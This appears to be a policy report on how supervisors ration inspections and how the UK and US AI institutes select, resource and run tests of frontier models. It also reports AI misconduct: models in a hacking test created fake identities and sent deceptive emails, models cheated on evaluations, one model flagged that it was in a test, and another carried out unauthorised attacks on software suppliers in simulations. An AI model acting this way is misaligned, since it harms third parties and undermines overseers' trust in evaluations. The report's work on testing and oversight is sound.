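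A supervisor can't observe the benefit of a single inspection, because it can't see the same firm both with and without one. Forecasts of injuries are easier to check, since the supervisor can wait and see how many happen. The forecasts of Johnson and colleagues explained about 70 percent of the variation between workplaces. To measure the benefit of inspections, the supervisor has to compare groups of similar firms, some inspected and some not, for reasons unrelated to their safety. Choosing which firms to inspect by lottery makes that comparison possible.

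### Do supervisors neglect the low tier?

Ranking firms by risk leaves a very large group at the bottom, and Black and Baldwin think supervisors are too comfortable about this. They argue that "low risk" means "low priority" and that the label can depend on office politics. A regulator may rate only as many risks "high" as it has staff to handle, and departments talk up their own risks to get more resources.

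Small risks can also add up. A regulator that scores farms one at a time will rate each one that washes a little effluent into a river as harmless, but scoring the practice shows that thousands of farms doing it cause serious pollution. The thrifts supervised from Little Rock posed the same problem, since hundreds of them could move into risky property loans at once. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, blame the financial economics of the day for supervisors' pre-2008 habit of judging banks one at a time.

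Low risks can change between reviews too. Black and Baldwin distinguish firms that couldn't do much harm even if badly run from firms that are safe only because their managers are good. A savings club with 200 members is in the first group. A small bank with many property loans and an excellent risk officer is in the second, and a supervisor that has put both firms in the bottom tier may not notice when the officer leaves.

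Hours spent on the bottom tier, however, have to be taken from other work, as Black and Baldwin accept. The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) adds that a regulator shouldn't try to balance high and low risks for its own sake, and should put its effort wherever the benefit is largest for the resources used. That is right, but it doesn't solve the problem of the farms. A supervisor that works out the benefit one firm at a time will undervalue measures such as thematic reviews, which deal with thousands of firms together and take little time for each.

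The survey results partly support the regulators, who mostly still supervised low-risk sites, using the same methods as elsewhere but less often or less intensively. Staff generally thought they were good at spotting changes in risk. Black and Baldwin give this confidence little weight, because satisfied staff may not be thinking critically, and officials in more senior policy jobs were less satisfied than field officers.

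Black and Baldwin also cite research in which inspections had little effect on compliance and longer gaps between them made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the evidence from American banks, whose bad loans rose when examiners came 98 days later. Perhaps septic tanks and dry cleaners, typical low-risk sites for an environmental regulator, change less in a year than a bank's lending does.

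In a companion article, Black and Baldwin propose a grid for choosing how to supervise, based on the nature of the risk and the nature of the firm. A stable risk at a cooperative firm might need only a data return, while a volatile risk at a careless firm would justify visits. This costs less than inspecting every firm, but the regulator first has to place each firm on the grid, and Black and Baldwin admit that it can't justify looking closely at thousands of small firms to do so.

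### Keeping some visits random

A supervisor that never inspects at random gives up some benefits, although some people think random inspection is a waste. *Smart Enforcement* (Blanc and Faure, 2018) describes the view that inspections should follow risk and target particular violators, and the Gujarat trial seems to support this view.

Ranking firms by predicted risk can weaken deterrence at the firms ranked last. Suppose that fixing a fault costs a firm £20,000 and that an inspector who found it would fine the firm £400,000. The firm saves money by fixing the fault only if its chance of an inspection is above 5 percent. A firm that knows it ranks near the bottom can assume its chance is zero. A witness told Canada's parliament that inspectors should combine risk-based visits with random ones, so that the same firms don't always expect them, and should also make visits prompted by complaints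 or audits (openparliament.ca).

The evidence for deterrence is weaker than the argument for it. The California study measured the effects of inspections only at inspected firms, not how the threat of inspection affected others. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on its list until an inspector arrived, so its lottery is unlikely to have deterred them beforehand.

The stronger reason for random visits is that they can reveal errors in the predictions. A supervisor might oversee 100 builders' lenders and 100 car lenders, with ten badly run firms in each group. It believes that the builders' lenders are riskier and makes all 20 of its yearly inspections there. It finds about two bad firms among them and none among the car lenders, because it never looked. When it feeds these results into next year's forecast, they seem to confirm its mistaken belief. If it had inspected four randomly chosen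 car lenders a year, then after five years it would have made 20 visits and found about two bad firms, the same rate as among the builders' lenders, which would be evidence that the groups were equally risky.

A supervisor can make some of its visits at random and lose little of their benefit. Suppose that it makes a tenth of its visits at random and that, as in Gujarat, a random visit does a third as much good as a chosen one. Its inspections would then do about 7 percent less good than if it chose every visit. The true loss should be smaller, because the supervisor would give up its least promising chosen visits first.

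Each year OSHA also added to its inspection list some workplaces that hadn't answered its survey or had reported very few injuries, to check whether the survey data could be trusted. A bank supervisor could do the same by examining a few of the small banks whose data look best.

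## How the US and UK AI institutes choose which models to test

The British and American AI institutes usually need a developer's consent to test a model before its release, whereas an OSHA inspector can inspect a workplace without warning. Their published criteria therefore explain only part of what they test, and in 2026 the White House began to influence the rest.

### Britain's criteria

The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Three months after opening, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it couldn't evaluate every released model and explained how it chose among them. It would estimate the risk that a model had harmful capabilities, using inputs such as the amount of computing used to train it, and consider how accessible the model was likely to be.

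Training compute and accessibility roughly correspond to probability and impact. Models trained with more computing have generally been more capable, so training compute is a clue to whether a model can do anything dangerous. Accessibility affects how much harm a dangerous model could do, because a model that anyone can download will reach more criminals than one that only 20 approved companies can use. AISI can estimate both without running the model, just as a bank supervisor can estimate impact from a balance sheet.

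Neither measure is precise. A developer can train a model specifically to write exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without using an unusual amount of computing power. AISI called its inputs proxies and said it wanted to replace them with more rigorous estimates.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave a more specific reason for its choice when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. It picked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate to be the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Testing the likely leader saves effort, because if the strongest open-weight model can't break into a network, the weaker ones probably can't either. This works less well for specialised models, such as those built for biology, which could be dangerous in one field without leading any general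 ranking.

AISI also rations its attention within each model. In 2024 it described automated sets of questions that give a broad but shallow picture of what a model can do. Its experts use the results to decide where to focus their attempts to get dangerous help out of the model or to break its safeguards.

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. It isn't a regulator and doesn't certify any model as safe.

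### AISI's size and record

The UK's AI Security Institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. By its own count, it has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on voluntary agreements for access. According to its blog, it works with Anthropic and OpenAI, expanded an existing partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added Microsoft in May 2026. The blog's reports on single models cover Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, OpenAI's o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but no Google or Microsoft model. AISI publishes selectively, so it may have tested models from both companies, and outsiders can't tell from the public record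 how it divides its time between developers.

### The American agreements

The American institute also started out as an AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Late that year it worked with the British institute to test o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

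In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its core mission survived the change, according to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities. The older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House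 pivots toward safety*, 2026).

CAISI's 40 evaluations can't be compared directly with AISI's 30 systems, because one system can go through several evaluations.

CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models for security flaws and hidden influence. The mandate lists risks but gives no rule for choosing between models. In practice, CAISI seems to test models from developers that have signed agreements, plus the strongest Chinese models.

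### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) described a dispute between the Commerce Department and the spy agencies over who should test such models, along with draft plans that favoured the spy agencies.

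President Trump settled most of the argument on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it.
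2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold. If it is, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. It can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, but CAISI has no role of its own in the process. The order also rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models.

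Benchmarks sort models better than training compute does, because they measure the dangerous skill directly. They also take more work, since someone has to run the model competently before anyone knows whether it needs closer testing. Bank supervisors have the same difficulty when they rank banks by their chance of failure.

### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the resulting framework to developers at the White House on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

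Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment, where even the developer's staff may have limited access.

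The framework leaves out open-weight models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the White House told developers so in August. AISI's accessibility criterion implies the opposite, since a developer can withdraw or patch a closed model after release but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. AISI found in July that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. So a skill that triggers a month of secure review for a closed model could appear in a downloadable model about half a year later, with no review.

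There are two reasons for excluding open-weight models, though neither makes them less useful to hackers. Chinese developers, who make many of the best ones, would be unlikely to give them to the NSA. The US government also wants American open models to spread, as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in a speech covered in Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

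It isn't clear how much the programme has been used. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he didn't say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one.

### The June limits

The government had already shown that it could delay a release without a framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which took them off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it widely on 9 July after officials agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this request was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

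The action against Anthropic wasn't based on a formal test or an agreed threshold, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. It apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards. The controls on Fable 5 ended in July.

The administration's position, according to an official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, is that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the export controls implicitly threaten every other developer, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

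### A small budget and a short reporting line

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A 1 percent rise in the federal bank supervisors' budgets would cost more than four times that amount. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told ABC 17 News that CAISI lacks the staff and computing that the big companies have for rigorous testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding.

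CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

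In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking that publication continue as far as possible. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) praises the NSA's expertise but argues that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

The halt wasn't total, as the NIST list of the centre's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the summer of 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide added in November, covers how to measure "uplift", or how much a model improves on what people could do without it. But the list has no report devoted to a single American model since late 2024. The public therefore knows more about how the American government rates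 Chinese models than about how it rates the American ones that most Americans use.

The administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI staff to the White House to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

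Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the new arrangement could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Northern Rock's supervisors had too little contact with senior management, and a testing centre is not much use if nobody powerful listens to it. But outsiders can check published findings more easily than findings that the White House receives privately.

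### Testing with and without consent

Developers that cooperate give testers time and, usually, a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. For instance, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that AISI's results on Mythos 5 appeared in the document Anthropic published with the model in June.

Deep access also carries risks. In July AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during a hacking test, with some of their safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included setting up fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI said they came from a few connected behaviours, and it has since tightened its security.

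Testers can assess a model without an agreement with its developer. Neither institute has announced one with Moonshot AI, which launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 as an online service and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

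The other test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

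The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark. Still, a week's work answered the most urgent question, whether Moonshot was about to release something as dangerous as the best American models. The answer was no, and it came out four days before the planned release of the weights, but neither institute could have stopped the release if the answer had been yes. Moonshot published the weights soon afterwards (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

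Anyone can test a model without the developer's consent once its weights are published. AISI planned to run its usual tests on Kimi K3 after its weights were released. Consent therefore matters most for closed models, because their developers can refuse early access and then offer the public only a version with safeguards on.

### Who tested the releases of August and September 2026

The public record of who tested what is patchy, and it comes from a mixture of institute publications, company statements and press reports.

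| Model and developer | Release | British testers | American testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | No published test | Published an assessment after release |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September, to approved partners | No access before launch | Reportedly had access |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Around the start of September | Tested before public release | No published test |
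| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September | Reportedly no access until after US testing | Asked to go first |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly no access until after US testing | Asked to go first |

The Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a developer had kept from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The information on the 22 September releases comes from Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which relied on Politico's unnamed sources and got no confirmation from either company.

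AISI can add information about a model even after its release. On 28 September, when GPT-6 Astra was already out, it reported that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Which government goes first

On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this had been its policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

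Neither company would comment. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1 that only some American organisations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic, and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. The spokesperson also said that no country could tackle the risks alone.

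Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it unserious for Britain to base a strategy on AISI beyond the next two years, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

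On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. Neither the White House nor the companies had yet responded at the time of Reuters' account, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The American reason was fair, because a government will want to fix any holes a new model can find in its computer systems before many other people have the model. But the order of testing matters when time is short. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and the American review takes the full 30 days. AISI can test the model in April if the developer gives it to approved partners for a month before the public launch, but has no time to test it before launch if the developer releases it to the public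 on 31 March.

Simultaneous testing would avoid this. It would also make better use of the two institutes' staff, because the American centre has an eighth of the British institute's money and the two have tested models together since 2024.

### Secret criteria

The most common complaint about the American framework is that only a few companies know the rules. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will switch to closed models that look government-approved, though leaving out open-weight models also spares their developers some work. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public can't work if only tech companies know what is in it.

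A developer can't easily contest the result either. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out that a developer can decline to join the programme but can't decline the label (Breaking Defense (2026)). The German state bank that didn't want ECB supervision lost its case, but it could at least read the criteria and argue about them in court.

The label could also determine who gets early access to the most powerful models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the government now has to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber security programmes. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. The Center for American Progress worries about two hypothetical cases. In one, an administration puts one political party on such a list and leaves out the other. In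 the other, a president blocks one company's model while letting a competitor in which his family has invested release its own.

The administration replies that the order forbids mandatory licensing and that it works with all the frontier developers to improve security without stifling innovation. This doesn't answer the complaint about secrecy, and Forlini couldn't establish why the framework was unpublished. AISI has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The reason for keeping the definition of a covered model secret is much weaker. Publishing it would tell developers who is in the upper tier and why, as the ECB's €30 billion threshold does for banks.

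### One agency as judge

The NSA's director helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and existing defence contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

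The proposal would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's science adviser, so the director doesn't decide entirely alone, but they all work for the same president.

Bank supervisors also write many of the scales they apply, so it isn't unusual for one agency to do both. The bigger difference is how much the public can learn after a mistake. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, outsiders could read two official reviews and the bank's confidential ratings. Nobody has promised similar disclosure if the NSA misjudges a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work so that people can see and question it.

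### Cyber attacks and everything else

The order's benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks wouldn't be a covered frontier model. CAISI is still responsible for biological and chemical risks, on its $10 million budget. AISI covers them too, and studies whether models deceive people, escape control or influence users.

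Putting cyber first makes sense. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, while AI-assisted biological attacks are still mostly a forecast. Hacking skill is also easier to measure, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Properly measuring how much a model helps with biological work requires watching people attempt the work with and without it.

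The simple model of supervisory hours supports giving cyber risk most of the attention, but not all of it. A supervisor that ignored the invented firm Crane would be slow to notice its growth. In the same way, if the US government reviewed only the AI models that crossed its hacking threshold, it would find out late about a model that was dangerous in some other way.

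## What one AI model test costs in people, time and computing

An institute that tests whether a model can hack needs a second set of tests and experts to find out whether the model could also help someone make a pathogen. All the testing has to fit into the days the developer allows before release. A full test has about eight steps, and the scarce resource differs from step to step.

### From access to write-up

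The tester and the developer first agree on how much access the tester will get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access also shows the tester some of the model's internal signals and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internals. Deeper access makes hidden abilities easier to find, but the developer has to arrange the legal agreements, temporary accounts and activity logs that protect its secrets. Some developers have no staff with the experience or time to do this.

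Next the tester connects the model to its own software and looks for the prompts and tools that help it perform best. Refusals and misuse filters can make a model look less skilled than it is if the tester checks only the scores. In AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, which covers nine models and 71 hacking tasks, one model refused 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off its developer's misuse filter in 30 percent.

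Automated question sets are quick to run. AISI has more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and a second model marks the answers against a scheme that experts wrote. Most of the expense comes from having experts write the questions, long before the model arrives.

Long agent tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network, use far more computing. The model works alone through many steps, and AISI normally gives it ten tries at each task because results vary between tries.

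Then specialists probe the model by hand to see whether it will give dangerous help or whether they can get past its safeguards. They usually try each scenario only once, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Some may also need security clearance, because a realistic picture of an attacker can depend on secret intelligence. Government testers have an advantage here. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the safety document published with the model, says that restrictions on information limited the company's understanding of who might misuse it to make weapons. Probing can also take much longer for some models than for others. For certain malicious requests, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

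The slowest step is a human trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave AI tools to half its participants, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Developers have since replaced every model in the study. Trials like this are more useful for working out which scores on cheaper tests should cause concern, and AISI uses them partly for this purpose.

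Someone then has to read what the model did, check the results and write them up. In 2024 AISI estimated that a light round of automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. A standard round with some manual work took one to two weeks, and the deepest kind took several weeks. AISI planned to go deeper only when a lighter round found something worrying or surprising.

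### How many days testers get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but developers usually allow less. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures from system cards and testers' reports. The table below includes METR, a non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group.

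| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
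| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 came near the European figure, because METR got its first version four weeks before the launch. These figures cover only tests whose length was published, so the usual window could be longer or shorter, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Staff numbers are even harder to find. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, more than 70 experts from Microsoft's testing team worked on it for several weeks, but Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so it isn't an independent tester.

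Charnock and colleagues think that in three weeks or less, testers can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. But a longer window can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer matches the released one.

The testing group Apollo Research received an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before its launch. The model's outputs repeatedly mentioned that it was in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo decided that better experiments would take too long and gave no formal assessment. That was probably right, because readers could easily have taken a rushed assessment as reassurance.

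### A low score from a short test

Testers cap the number of tokens (fragments of text, often a word or less) that a model may read and write on each attempt, which keeps a test affordable. Until late 2025 the cap did little harm, because most models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security firm Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests with much higher token limits, up to 50 million an attempt in AISI's tests. The newest models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allow, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

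AISI also found that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. Gaining roughly 5 more points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

Suppose a tester gives this model ten tries at a task. With 2 million tokens, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten fail and the tester reports the skill as absent. With 50 million, the chance is about 3 percent. A success in a short test is therefore good evidence that a model can do something, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't. AISI wants testers to publish their limits so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it lacks the skill or because the test stopped too soon.

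AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the gap in hours of human work. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could reliably finish hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could finish tasks that take about 14 hours. With a limit below 30 million tokens, no model completed the 20-hour simulated network that AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3.

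The finding is strongest for hacking. Models also improved on software and mathematics tests, but on a set of health questions every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. So a tester can probably limit tokens on the biology questions and use more on the hacking tasks.

The March tests cost about $10 an attempt on average, and always less than $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 710 in all, would cost about $7,100. But AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens. The $60 maximum was for 50 million tokens, so at the same rate an attempt using a billion tokens would cost up to $1,200, and 710 attempts up to about $850,000. Testing one model in one field would then take a twelfth of CAISI's yearly budget, though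 token prices may fall.

The tester therefore has to choose between depth and breadth. One attempt at 50 million tokens uses as many as 25 attempts at 2 million. In its three days with Opus 4.6, AISI looked mainly at whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and compared it with two earlier models. It found no sabotage, but warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and no other ways the model might cause harm.

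Better statistics can reduce the number of runs a test needs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough. In trials it cut 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs without changing the scores. Those trials used public question sets and writing tasks, so the saving may well be smaller on long hacking tasks, which testers can repeat fewer times anyway. The tool also calls for extra runs when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, since a rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

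### Reading the results

AISI tested nine models on 71 hacking tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, or 710 per model. Many were as long as a novel. Even at two hours each, one person would need about 1,420 hours, most of a working year, to read the transcripts for a single model. CAISI decided that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible and built a system that uses AI models to search them for problems.

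Models sometimes cheat at tests, so testers have to check the successes as well as the failures. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

AI models now mark answers, read transcripts and repair the testing software. Because time was short, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the system testing it and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant danger in this case but acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence its own evaluation. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision.

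People still choose the risks to look for, design most of the tasks and decide what a result means. An institute could limit the circularity by using one developer's model to read the transcripts of another's. It could also have staff read a small random sample of the transcripts by hand, for the same reason OSHA inspects some workplaces whose figures look fine.

### What carries over to the next test

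AISI's free testing software, Inspect, runs the tests and records what the model did. CAISI uses it too, so it doesn't have to build its own. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a companion tool for analyzing transcripts. Another tool, optstop, takes only a few lines of code to add. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI continues its work on using AI to find faults in tests.

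Testers can reuse their tasks, along with the scores of human experts and earlier models, until new models solve nearly all of the tasks. The test then can't distinguish between those models, and someone has to write harder tasks. The AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow hacking problems, even with the 2.5 million limit. The longest would take a person 12 hours.

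The rest of the work has to be repeated for each model. Testers have to get access to the new version, learn how to get good work from it, probe its safeguards and interpret what it did. Standard terms would shorten the negotiation over access, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but no tool will shorten the expert probing by much.

### A year of releases

Anthropic released at least nine models between 5 February and 22 September 2026: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This counts each Fable and Mythos pair once, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 pair describes the two as one model with different safeguards. The average gap between releases was 29 days, so a team that gave each model the EU's 20 business days would have worked on Anthropic's models almost without a break.

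OpenAI adds at least five models in the same period (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and three versions of GPT-6). Four Chinese models that AISI or CAISI tested bring the total to 18 in nine months, or 24 a year. That count leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, so the estimate assumed here is 30 a year. That is about twice the rate at which AISI tested systems in its first two years.

The table below estimates the staff needed to test those 30 releases. No institute publishes its team sizes, so those are assumptions, as is the 44-week working year. The durations roughly follow AISI's 2024 estimates and the EU's code.

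| Test for every release | Assumed team and time | Person-weeks per model | Staff needed for 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, mostly automated | 5 people, 2 weeks | 10 | 7 |
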